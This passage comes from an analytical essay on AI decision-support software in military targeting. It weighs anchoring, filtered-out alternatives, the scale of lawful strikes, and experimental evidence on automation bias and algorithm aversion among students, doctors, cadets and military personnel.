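Inflated scores can also distort the assessment of proportionality. A commander who believes a target is twice as valuable as it is may accept civilian deaths he would otherwise have judged excessive. If the formula also subtracts expected civilian harm from the score, targets whose harm the staff has underestimated will accumulate at the top of the list. Both can happen without anyone cheating or being careless.

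### Anchors and list positions

People shift their estimates towards the first number they see, an effect called anchoring. In an experiment described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked participants whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group that saw 10 and 45 in the group that saw 65, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question.

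Evidence on list position comes from web search. Pan, Hembrooke, Joachims and colleagues tracked students' eyes as they used Google, and secretly reversed the order of the results for some of them (*In Google We Trust*, 2007). Those students still favoured results near the top, even though these were now less relevant. But they looked around more than students who saw the normal order, so they were still using some judgement.

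Neither experiment involved targeting. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting*, a peer-reviewed legal article, applies the idea of anchoring to military target lists. It argues that a top ranking can anchor a commander's judgment of a person's value as a target, and that an early casualty estimate can do the same for expected civilian harm. The prediction is reasonable, but the article doesn't test it on officers.

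Officers may also respond differently from the participants in these studies. The number on the wheel was meaningless, whereas a targeting score usually contains real information, so an officer who moves her estimate towards it isn't necessarily making a mistake. She does make a mistake if she takes an inflated 3 at face value and adjusts only slightly after seeing the blurry video. Students searching the web could stop at the first good answer, but an officer has to rule on every nomination she opens, so position probably affects her mainly through time and fatigue. If she works from the top down, she reviews the band with five errors while she is fresh and reaches the band with 240 at the end of her shift, after a long run of correct nominations has got her used to saying yes.

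### Alternatives that never reach the commander

*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) is about options the reviewer never sees. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US Special Operations Command, describes a commander whose aircraft have minutes of fuel left when software highlights a single building. Other targets, other explanations of the same evidence and the option of not striking may all have dropped out before reaching the screen. The commander can only approve or refuse what is left.

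Talbert distinguishes the triage trap from automation bias. In automation bias, as he defines it, a commander sees several plausible targets and picks the wrong one by giving the software's recommendation too much weight. In the triage trap, the software has already filtered out the alternatives. He contrasts this with the Patriot missile crews of 2003, who had contradictory evidence available and gave it too little weight. He argues that the two problems need different remedies. Training officers to be sceptical may help them weigh the options in front of them, but it can't show them options the software has removed. Nor, he argues, does military doctrine solve the problem, since it sets out who may decide and how commanders delegate authority, but is written on the assumption that they can see the options.

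For the lorry, the missing options might include the possibility that it is carrying pipes, a second drone pass, a checkpoint further along the road, or an attack on an unoccupied launch site. These omissions also matter legally, because Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers who can choose between several military objectives offering a similar advantage to pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. A commander who sees only one objective can't make that comparison. Distrust of machines wouldn't help him make it, even if officers generally turn out to be as wary of software as the participants in an experiment by Shereshevsky, a law scholar at the University of Haifa, and two colleagues.

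The two problems overlap more than Talbert suggests. Researchers already attribute omission errors, in which a person misses what the software didn't flag, to automation bias. His own example looks like an omission error. In a training exercise, software monitoring hotel cameras lost track of a man who left by a side door in a simple disguise with his head lowered. It moved that camera's feed down the list and promoted others. After another sensor suggested that the man had left, an analyst rewound the footage and recognised his uneven walk. The feed had been available all along, but the analyst had lacked a reason to look at it. Talbert's distinction works better when the person has no way to look, because the software has discarded the alternative or the display can't show it.

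A second test is whether a human staff would have hidden the same options, and often it would. An analyst may think of pipes, dismiss the idea and leave it out of the file. Staff officers may brief the commander on only one recommended plan because he has five minutes. A team that can examine only ten of 1,000 vehicles a day will never consider the other 990, whereas software may look at them. In these cases, going back to a human list would not restore the missing alternative.

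But military staffs also had ways of keeping rejected options visible. *FM 6-20-10*, an older US Army targeting manual, calls for a prioritised list with a projected "cut line" that shows which targets the force will not strike. The units that nominated those targets can see where they fell and object. In deliberate targeting, where planners have time to prepare, NATO staff validate a target before they decide its priority, which includes checking that an attack would be lawful and that the sources are credible. The cut line therefore falls among targets that people have already examined. If software ranks raw nominations before anyone has validated them, rank determines which ones get a proper examination, and nobody may know enough about the rest to object.

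Software does have the advantage that it can store everything it discards. An investigator could search that archive for the second-best explanation, but could not recover a doubt that an analyst never wrote down. So whether a commander sees more or fewer real alternatives with software than without it depends on how the army sets it up. Talbert would probably agree, since he calls the trap an institutional problem rather than a software one. But his evidence doesn't show how many options a human staff would have given the same commander. It consists of exercises, an imagined strike, and reporting on Lavender that he himself calls politically contested.

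### When every target is lawful

Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky argue that faster target production could greatly increase civilian harm even if the ranking is sound and reviewers catch every wrong nomination. Their article, *Military AI and the Specter of the Limitless War*, appears in International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026). Shereshevsky gives a shorter version of the argument in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026).

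International humanitarian law doesn't oblige an army to attack every lawful target. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't find and process more targets. Shereshevsky contrasts a human-led process that identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year with software that generates 50 in a day. As capacity grows, an army can attack more of the targets the law permits. He worries most about wars in which the two sides hate each other, because moral and practical restraint are weakest there and limited capacity may have been the main restraint left.

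Suppose an army's staff can prepare 100 lawful targets, and each strike kills one bystander, a loss the law permits because it is proportionate to the military advantage. The strikes kill 100 bystanders in total. If software lets the army strike 1,000 such targets, 1,000 bystanders die. No reviewer has made a mistake in either case. The proportionality rule doesn't limit the total because commanders apply it to each attack separately.

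A staff that can prepare only 100 targets will presumably choose the most important ones, so the next 900 in the ranking will on average have less military value. A strict reviewer would refuse more of those, because a smaller military advantage justifies less civilian harm. But the law leaves commanders broad discretion over what counts as excessive harm, so a target of modest value may still be approved.

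The figures for speed are suggestive at best. Mimran told AFCEA that the Gospel provides around 200 targets in a week to ten days, while 20 to 30 intelligence officers would need around 300 days to produce as many. That makes the software 30 to 43 times as fast, on one expert's estimate. The estimate also covers only how fast targets are produced, not how fast they are struck, and an army may run short of aircraft or bombs before it runs short of targets. Shereshevsky says that the argument about restraint rests on theoretical analysis, not empirical findings.

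Shereshevsky and Shany explore several responses, and Shereshevsky describes one in detail, a stricter proportionality rule for strikes that use decision-support systems. The law could presume that such a strike is illegal if civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. He concedes that "high-value" would be hard to define. The rule might also encourage defenders to place more fighters among civilians, because that would make more strikes illegal.

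Both versions run into problems from earlier in the process. A high-value test would rely on estimates of value, which are most inflated at the top of the list, and an army that wanted more targets could award more points. *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* objects to the casualty cut-offs that US forces once used to decide when a strike needed higher approval, because such a number can come to define how many deaths are acceptable. Commanders might likewise treat a fixed legal threshold as an allowance. The threshold would still limit the worst individual strikes, but 1,000 strikes just below it could kill a great many people.

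The proposal also assumes that the software affects the scale of destruction. Shereshevsky leaves open whether armies in bitter urban wars would do much less damage without it, or would attack as widely as human staffs could manage. Bombers and artillery devastated Dresden and Grozny without any such tool. The earlier conflicts that Mimran describes, in which Israeli forces ran out of targets after a few weeks, may help answer this. If the bombing slowed when the targets ran out, the shortage was restraining it, and software that ends the shortage removes the restraint. If commanders kept up the pace and struck on weaker intelligence, the shortage was protecting few people.

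## Laboratory research on automation bias

The catch rates of 30% and 80% in the district of 100,000 vehicles were only illustrations. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how often people catch an automated aid's mistakes, first in simulated cockpits and later often with doctors.

### Simulated flights with an imperfect aid

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work she did with Kathleen Mosier and others, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred on the symbol for their aircraft, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events in all.

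Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid then failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions on six other occasions. Students could have avoided all 12 errors by checking the gauges and the map.

Students with an aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, while students without one missed 3%. The aided students also followed 65% of the aid's wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

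The students underrated the aid, estimating on average that 82% of its instructions were right when the true figure was 94%. Those who gave lower estimates made fewer errors themselves. Errors were more common among students who felt they could leave the aid to monitor the gauges.

Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit display showed a false engine-fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of fire they could check. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, although they later wrote in a questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

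Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that pilots were also likely to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared. If targeting officers do the same, an officer who tells investigators that she saw a crew beside the launcher may be sincere but wrong, which would make her memory poor evidence of what she checked.

### Did they look at the gauges?

A student who follows a wrong instruction from an automated aid may not have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and believed the aid anyway. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, an article on the ethics of such errors, calls the first weak automation bias and the second strong automation bias, and plausibly links the weak kind to negligence.

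Skitka used a written scenario to test whether people trust a computer over conflicting gauges when they have both readings. Seventy students imagined themselves as pilots whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed that the other was failing. They made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, each time knowing how reliable the computer and the gauges were. On average they favoured neither source, and mostly followed whichever was more reliable. Another 69 students, deciding whether to stop a car, showed no average preference for the computer either. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had probably acted without checking, since people who had both readings weighed them sensibly.

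The students made imaginary choices, with no joystick to handle and nothing at stake. Some also consistently favoured the computer and others the gauges, a difference that is lost in the average. The result still matters for the design of a targeting screen, because an officer may weigh a second drone's footage fairly if it is playing next to the first, but never open it if it is in another window.

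The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably. A targeting system that requires one click to approve a target but a written explanation to refuse it would create the same incentive to let errors stand.

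### Workload, expertise, crews and accountability

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010). They concluded that both novices and experts show automation bias, whether alone or in teams, and their explanation centered on attention. Two later reviews, by Goddard and colleagues (2012) and Lyell and Coiera (2017), looked for the conditions that make the bias worse.

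Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, summarise work by Goddard and colleagues and by Lyell and Coiera. Goddard and colleagues found that people rely less on an aid when they have experience and confidence in their own judgement, and more when they face a heavy workload, complex tasks or time pressure. They considered a person's general tendency to trust to be the strongest influence. Lyell and Coiera found the bias even in people with only one task to do. They attribute it mainly to mental overload, and say that people accept more of an aid's output unchecked when it is harder to verify. Verifying a claim that a man's phone calls resemble a militant's could take a day, far longer than checking a gauge.

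The evidence on time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, cites one study in which people relied more on automation when short of time and another in which they relied on it less. An experiment by Cao and colleagues (2023), included in Romeo and Conti's review, may help reconcile these findings. Participants with less time for a final decision stayed closer to the AI's suggestion, but those who had longer to look at the problem beforehand trusted their own judgement more, and on spatial puzzles people resisted the suggestion even when rushed. A hurried officer therefore won't necessarily defer to the software. She may instead rely on her own first impression, which is no safer if it is wrong.

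In Skitka's next experiment, 48 students flew alone and 48 pairs flew together. The pairs missed as many unannounced events and followed as many wrong instructions as the individuals. But the second student in each pair was also doing multiplication problems and could not press the buttons. That role resembles a busy colleague at the next desk much more than a second reviewer who examines the evidence separately and can veto a strike.

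Officials often point out that a named person must answer for each strike. When Mosier and colleagues told professional pilots that they would be accountable for their performance, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but careful people may be more likely to feel that way. In a 2000 experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, students made fewer errors when they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. What a person expects to answer for seems to matter, since an officer who expects questions only about the number of targets she processed has little reason to check them.

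### Doctors with wrong suggestions

Romeo and Conti review 35 experimental studies from 2015 to 2025, with 19,774 participants. Eleven concern health care and five concern national security. The health care studies are useful because the participants are trained professionals doing work they know well.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one of the clearest experiments, by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). Twenty-seven radiologists each graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

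| Radiologists | Correct grades, right suggestion | Correct grades, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half the images right when the suggestion was wrong. The drop probably overstates the harm from wrong suggestions, because correct ones may have raised the scores in the first column. The grading scale also has several steps, so a radiologist can be wrong by a single step, whereas an officer either approves or refuses a target. But a fall from four in five images right to one in five is unlikely without the influence of wrong suggestions, unless those images happened to be much harder.

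Bond and colleagues (2018) found a similar result with electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity. They showed 30 physicians recordings with an automated diagnosis that was wrong half the time. Wrong diagnoses cut accuracy from 85% to 42% among doctors training in cardiology and from 86% to 27% among the others. Many physicians evidently still relied on the software, although anyone who noticed how often it was wrong should have ignored it.

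Figures from patient care look somewhat better. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of automated readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The error led to unnecessary drugs in 10% of cases. A doctor with a patient can take a pulse, ask questions and repeat the test, which may be why clinicians caught more errors in patient care than in the experiment. The two studies covered different diagnoses, so this comparison is only suggestive.

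Experience usually reduces automation bias. In a study of 210 nurses and physicians assessing wounds, Kücking and colleagues (2024) found that diagnostic skill and specific training in wound care protected against following wrong advice. Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more here than general seniority. For the lorry, the useful expert would be someone who has seen many pipe deliveries and many launchers from above, and that may not be the highest-ranking officer.

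Researchers also disagree about how to count the bias. Most studies in the review count every agreement with wrong advice, including cases where the participant would have made the same mistake unaided. According to *Stuck on Suggestions*, Goddard and colleagues proposed a stricter measure that counts only cases where a person first judges correctly and then changes their mind because of the aid. This measure would count an officer who first thought "pipes" and then deferred to the label, but not one who would have taken the pipes for a launcher anyway. But if the label is on the screen from the start, the officer makes no unaided judgement to record, and an army could not tell from its own files whether the officer would have made the mistake without the label.

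Three studies in Romeo and Conti's review found no general automation bias. In one, by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), participants decided whether to end teachers' contracts, and they followed an algorithm's low scores more readily for teachers with Moroccan-sounding names than for Dutch teachers. They used the algorithm selectively, to support what they already believed. Training an officer to distrust software would not correct this. If she already suspects everyone in a certain district, she may accept a nomination from that district because it seems to confirm her suspicion, while scrutinising others carefully.

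### Why people check a reliable aid less

Better software makes fewer mistakes, but people may catch a smaller share of them. Suppose an officer needs two minutes to check a nomination. If the software is wrong one time in five, she finds an error about every ten minutes. If it is wrong one time in 200, she finds one about every six hours and 40 minutes, and the other 199 checks only confirm that the software was right. The commander is waiting for targets, so the officer shortens her checks and then starts to skip them. She sees no consequence, because the next few dozen nominations are also right. By the time a wrong one appears, she is paying attention to something else.

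In a 1993 study by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while automation monitored the engines for faults. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, participants caught about a third of the faults it missed. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they caught about four-fifths. Other participants, whose only task was to watch the engines, caught nearly all of the missed faults.

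The experiment is better evidence about steady reliability than about high reliability, but it does show that competing tasks matter. This gives some reason for hope about targeting, since an army could give reviewers no other work. A full-time reviewer would still have to get through hundreds of nearly identical nominations, though, which also strains attention.

Knowing that a system is imperfect does not prevent people from relying on it too much. Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, tested the company's Autopilot driving system in the weeks before its first fatal US crash, in 2016. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email in which he admitted driving past exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls, and added that this was not a recommended use. In the fatal crash, Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky while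 the driver was watching a film.

More reliable software can therefore result in more wrong nominations getting past the officer. If wrong nominations fall from 10% to 5% of the total but the officer's catch rate falls from 80% to 50%, the errors she misses rise from 2% to 2.5% of all nominations. A large enough improvement in the software outweighs any loss of vigilance. If only 1% of nominations were wrong, fewer errors would get through than at the start, even if she caught none. An army that upgrades its recogniser needs to measure the catch rate again, because the old rate was measured with people using a less reliable one.

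### When people reject a good algorithm

*Algorithm Aversion*, a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, named the tendency to avoid algorithms after seeing them err. In several of its experiments, participants predicted how well business students would do from their application data. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on a statistical model's predictions or on a human's, usually their own. The model was more accurate, but participants who had watched it make predictions, and had therefore seen it err, chose it less often than those who hadn't, even if they had also seen it outperform the human.

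Logg, Minson and Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that ordinary participants gave more weight to advice they believed came from an algorithm than to advice they believed came from a person. In one of their experiments, national security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary participants did, which made their estimates less accurate. Expertise can therefore lead people to discount good advice as well as bad.

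How much people rely on a system seems to depend a good deal on what they see it do first. In an experiment by Nourani and colleagues (2022), described by Romeo and Conti, participants who first encountered a system's strengths relied on it more and made more errors. Those who first encountered its weaknesses made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. Experts revised their trust with experience, while novices were more prone to automation bias. The radiologists in Dratsch's study began with ten correct suggestions, which may partly explain why they were so easily misled afterwards. An officer who starts with the most certain nominations on a ranked list has a similar first experience of the system.

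The type of task may also affect how much people rely on a machine. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) suggest that people trust machines with calculation and measurement but prefer humans for social or ethical judgements. If so, an officer might readily accept the label "rocket launcher" but be warier of a score for a person's hostility, although both come from similar software. Romeo and Conti point out that the theory does not explain why people doing the same task sometimes rely on a machine too much and sometimes refuse to rely on it.

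Stated distrust is also a poor guide to behaviour. Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave radiologists and other physicians diagnostic advice, some of it labelled as coming from AI. The radiologists rated the AI advice as lower in quality but relied on it anyway. An army whose officers say in a survey that they are sceptical of targeting software therefore still doesn't know whether they reject its wrong nominations.

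### Do people and machines do better together?

Governments justify human review partly by arguing that a person and a machine together make fewer mistakes than either alone. Skitka's flight experiment provides a rough test of this claim. The automated aid was right on 88 of the 100 events. Students averaged 83.7 correct without the aid and 88.7 with it, a gain of five events over working unaided but less than one over the aid alone.

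The difference was small because the aided students' corrections and errors almost cancelled out. They corrected 5.6 of the aid's 12 failures, but responded wrongly or not at all to five of the 88 events on which it was correct. If they had relied on the aid when it was right and performed like the unaided students when it was not, they would have scored almost 100.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Combining the two tended to improve on the better performer's results when that was the human, but to worsen them when it was the AI.

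The experiments show that human review can fail to improve overall accuracy, which seems to count against it once a recogniser outperforms the officer. But they leave open whether review protects civilians, because accuracy scores generally treat all errors alike, and errors in targeting have very different consequences. Suppose the software makes 100 nominations, ten of them wrong, and the officer refuses six of the wrong ones and eight of the valid ones. She has lowered accuracy by correcting six mistakes and introducing eight. She has also prevented six wrongful strikes in exchange for eight lost or delayed targets, which a government that takes its duty to civilians seriously might well accept.

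### From gauges to target lists

The students in the simulator could always check a correct gauge, whereas a targeting officer may have only a poor image and an old report. The rates at which people catch errors in the laboratory mostly measure whether they use good evidence when they have it. The rates could be even lower when the evidence is bad.

Other differences suggest that an officer may do better than the students. The students were doing several tasks at once for course credit, whereas a trained analyst, a lawyer and a commander may all review a strike. Experimenters also plant many errors to have enough to count, and in the electrocardiogram study up to half of all suggestions were wrong. An army that discovered such a high error rate would presumably stop using the software.

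A unit may not find out that its software has made a mistake, because feedback from strikes is so poor. A radiologist can later learn from a biopsy whether a grade was right. But when analysts mistakenly record a burnt lorry as a destroyed launcher, the officer who approved the strike counts it as another success for the software and trusts it more. The aversion to algorithms that Dietvorst and colleagues observed depends on seeing the algorithm err, so it is less likely to develop in a unit that rarely learns of the software's errors. Officers may still be wary for other reasons, such as news reports or a dislike of machines in war, but that wariness would not help them identify which nominations are wrong.

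Officers may also unknowingly adopt the software's threshold for nominating targets. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* describes a mine-detection task in which people used an automated target recognition aid. Those who did not know the aid's false-alarm rate reported mines more readily when the aid had a lower threshold for reporting them, although mines were no more common. If an army lowers the threshold to get more nominations, its reviewers may also approve them more readily.

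The little evidence available does not support relying on people to check a machine's output more carefully when lives depend on it. The students in Skitka's aircraft scenario made the same choices whether or not a mistake was described as very dangerous. In an experiment by Sato and colleagues (2020), summarised by Romeo and Conti, participants used a warning system that was right only 70% of the time. Those in the high-risk condition trusted it more, particularly when they were busy, although they kept monitoring it. Both experiments simulated the danger, as any ethical experiment would have to.

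## Experiments on military targeting decisions

Skitka tested students in a flight simulator and Dratsch tested radiologists, so neither study directly shows what people do when software nominates a military target. A few newer experiments come closer because they use military tasks, and some of them tested officer cadets or serving personnel. In most of these experiments people were reluctant to follow the machine, which is reassuring only if they were reluctant when it was wrong.

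### Friend or enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail to judge whether it belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They practised on five clear pictures with no time limit, and learned after each one whether they were right. They then did ten harder rounds, each with seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft whose features were partly or wholly hidden.

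In each round, the participant first gave an answer. In most rounds, a supposed team member then offered a view, and the participant could keep or change the answer. The researchers described this team member as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested on such aircraft or still in testing. Regardless of the description, the advice was right or wrong at random, so about half of it was wrong.

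Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. A well-tested human adviser persuaded them more often than a well-tested algorithm, but among advisers still in testing, the algorithm persuaded them more often.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know how knowledge of AI affects people's willingness to change their answers on an algorithm's advice. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to be wary of it, people who knew a little to overrate it, and people who knew a lot to have a sensible view of it. They measured knowledge with an index that combined a two-question quiz, experience with programming and AI applications, and general exposure to AI. By their estimates, people at the bottom of the index changed their answers on an algorithm's advice 20% of the time, people in the middle 25%, and people at the top 16%.

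The curve is fairly shallow, and only 25 of the 9,000 participants were at its upper end, having answered both quiz questions correctly. If the curve holds for soldiers, though, one introductory lecture on AI could make officers more inclined to follow an AI's recommendations than no teaching at all.

Some switches corrected a mistake rather than causing one. Horowitz and Kahn examined the switches of participants who had done badly during practice. When those with the least AI background switched on an algorithm's advice, about half their switches were from a wrong answer to the right one, and the other half were from the right answer to a wrong one. Among those with the most background, nearly 70% of switches were improvements. A reviewer of targets needs to be able to choose when to follow the machine, and a low overall rate of agreement with it doesn't show that she can.

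Participants also did little better than chance at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following a tested algorithm. Many of the switches were therefore reasonable given what the participants knew, and it would be unfair to call them automation bias.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025 Kahn and Horowitz repeated the experiment at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with Laura Resnick Samotin, who works there. The director of a compulsory international relations course emailed 529 cadets, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed the survey. *What is Human in Judgment* compares these cadets with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

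The main comparison covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets gave up their own answer for a wrong one from the AI in 20 of 516 such rounds (3.9%), and members of the public did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%).

Those percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because the totals include rounds in which the AI was right. If half the advice was wrong, the cadets had roughly 258 opportunities to follow wrong advice and the public had 796, which gives rates of 7.8% and 18.0%. The researchers estimated rates of 8.3% and 18.2% for the wrong-advice rounds alone, after adjusting for age, sex, practice score, AI background and attitudes to AI. By either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public.

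It would be easy to conclude that the cadets caught the other 92% of the AI's errors. But in some of those rounds the cadet had already made the same mistake, and the AI merely confirmed it. Cadets had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, and the public 52%. If their first answers in the later rounds were equally good, the results would look roughly like this:

| | Cadets | Public |
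|---|---|---|
| Rounds with wrong AI advice | 258 | 796 |
| First answer already wrong | 59 | 382 |
| First answer right, then switched | 20 | 143 |
| AI's error caught | 179 (69%) | 271 (34%) |

On this estimate, the cadets missed 79 of the AI's errors, only 20 of them because they deferred to it. Without automation bias, they would have caught 77% of the errors instead of 69%. The improvement would probably have been smaller still, because the later rounds were harder than the practice ones. If so, most of the missed errors came from cadets who couldn't identify the aircraft themselves, and more scepticism about AI would not have helped them.

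The paper also reports that participants rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds (44.4% for the cadets and 45.1% for the public). For the cadets, this is weak evidence of algorithm aversion, or of a tendency to reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. Most of their "rejections" seem to be rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start, so there was nothing to change. The cadets' 44.4% is 229 rounds, which would be nearly 90% of the roughly 258 rounds in which they received correct advice. Yet correct advice can contradict only a wrong first answer, and going by the practice scores, cadets gave one in about 60 of those rounds. The researchers also warn that keeping an answer may reflect confidence in it rather than distrust of the AI.

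The difference between cadets and the public in following wrong advice is more solid, but its cause is unclear. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin suggest that military education and exposure to AI make people better judges of when to rely on it, but say they can't prove this. The cadets did know more about AI, with 14% answering both quiz questions correctly, and their academy's theme that year was the relationship between human and machine in war. But in the adjusted comparison, knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice, which fits poorly with the suggested explanation. The public sample also came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. The researchers argue that the time gap matters little because recognising aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology.

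Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively as when it was still in testing. Members of the public in this age group hardly distinguished between the two. The researchers regard the cadets' behaviour as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and it is sensible to rely more on a system that has passed its tests, but the "tested" adviser was no more accurate here. Relying on such assurances is safe only if they are true, and the officer reviewing the lorry would have no way to check them.

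Cadets were more likely than the public to say that they found AI exciting and saw many beneficial uses for it. But slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the public agreed by a margin of 27 percentage points. Paul Lushenko's 2025 survey experiment in the US military and an earlier survey of cadets suggested a similar mix of enthusiasm and caution. *What is Human in Judgment* summarises that work as showing trust in AI in theory alongside a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". Such surveys record what personnel say they would trust, which can be a poor guide to behaviour, as with the radiologists who rated AI advice poorly but followed it anyway.

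The experiment also can't detect omission errors, such as an officer failing to search the ditch because the software marked nobody there. Participants looked at every aircraft and answered before any advice arrived, and in rounds without advice they couldn't revise their answer. Because they answered first, the experiment measures whether people abandon a judgement they have already made. The officer reviewing the lorry sees the label "rocket launcher" before she has formed a judgement, so it may influence her more than these figures suggest.

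### Australian cadets at a remote gun

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues displayed labels on the screen from the beginning. In 2024 they asked 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy to imagine operating a remote-controlled gun 500 metres from a checkpoint to protect colleagues on reconnaissance. Each trainee watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds and either used a mouse to shoot or held fire. Their orders were to shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent.

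In one set of clips, a stranger came out of a cabin and approached a colleague, carrying a rifle or a camera and wearing military or civilian clothes. In the other, a man or a woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Some clips had correct labels like those recognition software produces, some had incorrect ones, and some had none. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to how often trainees made the right decision.

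The trainees in Dobos and colleagues' experiment apparently relied on their own eyes. The researchers point out that optimists and pessimists about military AI both assume soldiers will pay attention to it. They had warned the trainees that the labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels altogether. They also suggest that people are more comfortable with their own senses than with an unfamiliar technology.

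But the trainees' own eyes didn't serve them especially well. Dobos and colleagues publish their results as model coefficients, and if these come from an ordinary logit model, a formula turns them into probabilities:

probability of a correct decision = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Averaged over clothing and labels, x for the higher-resolution cabin clips is 0.84 + 1.72 when the stranger has a rifle and 0.84 − 1.72 when he has a camera. This gives a 93% chance of correctly shooting the man with the rifle, but only a 29% chance of correctly sparing the man with the camera. At lower resolution, the chances are 82% and 14%. On this reading, most trainees shot the man with the camera.

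Perhaps the camera looked like a weapon, or perhaps the trainees took the man's approach as a sign of hostile intent, which a label naming an object can't settle. Either way, their decisions had plenty of room to improve, and there is no sign that a correct label improved them. In the clips with phones and guns, the same calculation gives about 95% correct decisions on average, so the labels could hardly have helped there.

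An experiment of this size can also miss a fairly large effect. In the higher-resolution cabin clips, the estimated effect of a correct label is zero, but given the margin of error, a label could change the 29% to anywhere between about 22% and 38%. At the upper end, labels would save about one more cameraman in 11, which would matter to an army.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found almost the opposite in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In a visual task, participants had to distinguish enemy combatants from civilians under uncertainty while a humanlike robot advised them on whether to kill. They trusted the robot too much, and their trust didn't depend on whether it was physically present or on a screen.

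One likely reason for the difference is how much people could see. The Australian trainees watched a person walk towards their colleagues for many seconds and formed a strong impression of their own, right or wrong. Holbrook and colleagues deliberately left their participants uncertain. A reviewer looking at an indistinct grey shape at dusk is more like the people who took the robot's advice.

### A replica of a real targeting system

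Shereshevsky worked with Michael Gross, a political scientist at the University of Haifa, and Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech to run the largest of the experiments on military personnel. *Black Box Warfare*, published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026, reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers reconstructed the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, and tested how it affected strike decisions.

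The University of Haifa's project plan, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, did not predict which source participants would favor. They might defer to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or they might prefer human analysts because AI has limitations and it is unclear who answers for its mistakes. According to Shereshevsky, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the expected civilian harm was high. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

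The researchers report "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion" in their abstract, which the security writer Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*. They also say that features explaining the software's recommendations reduced this aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation. Shereshevsky says the researchers found no evidence of automation bias. He criticises legal and ethical scholars for assuming, usually without testing it, that people will rubber-stamp whatever a targeting system recommends.

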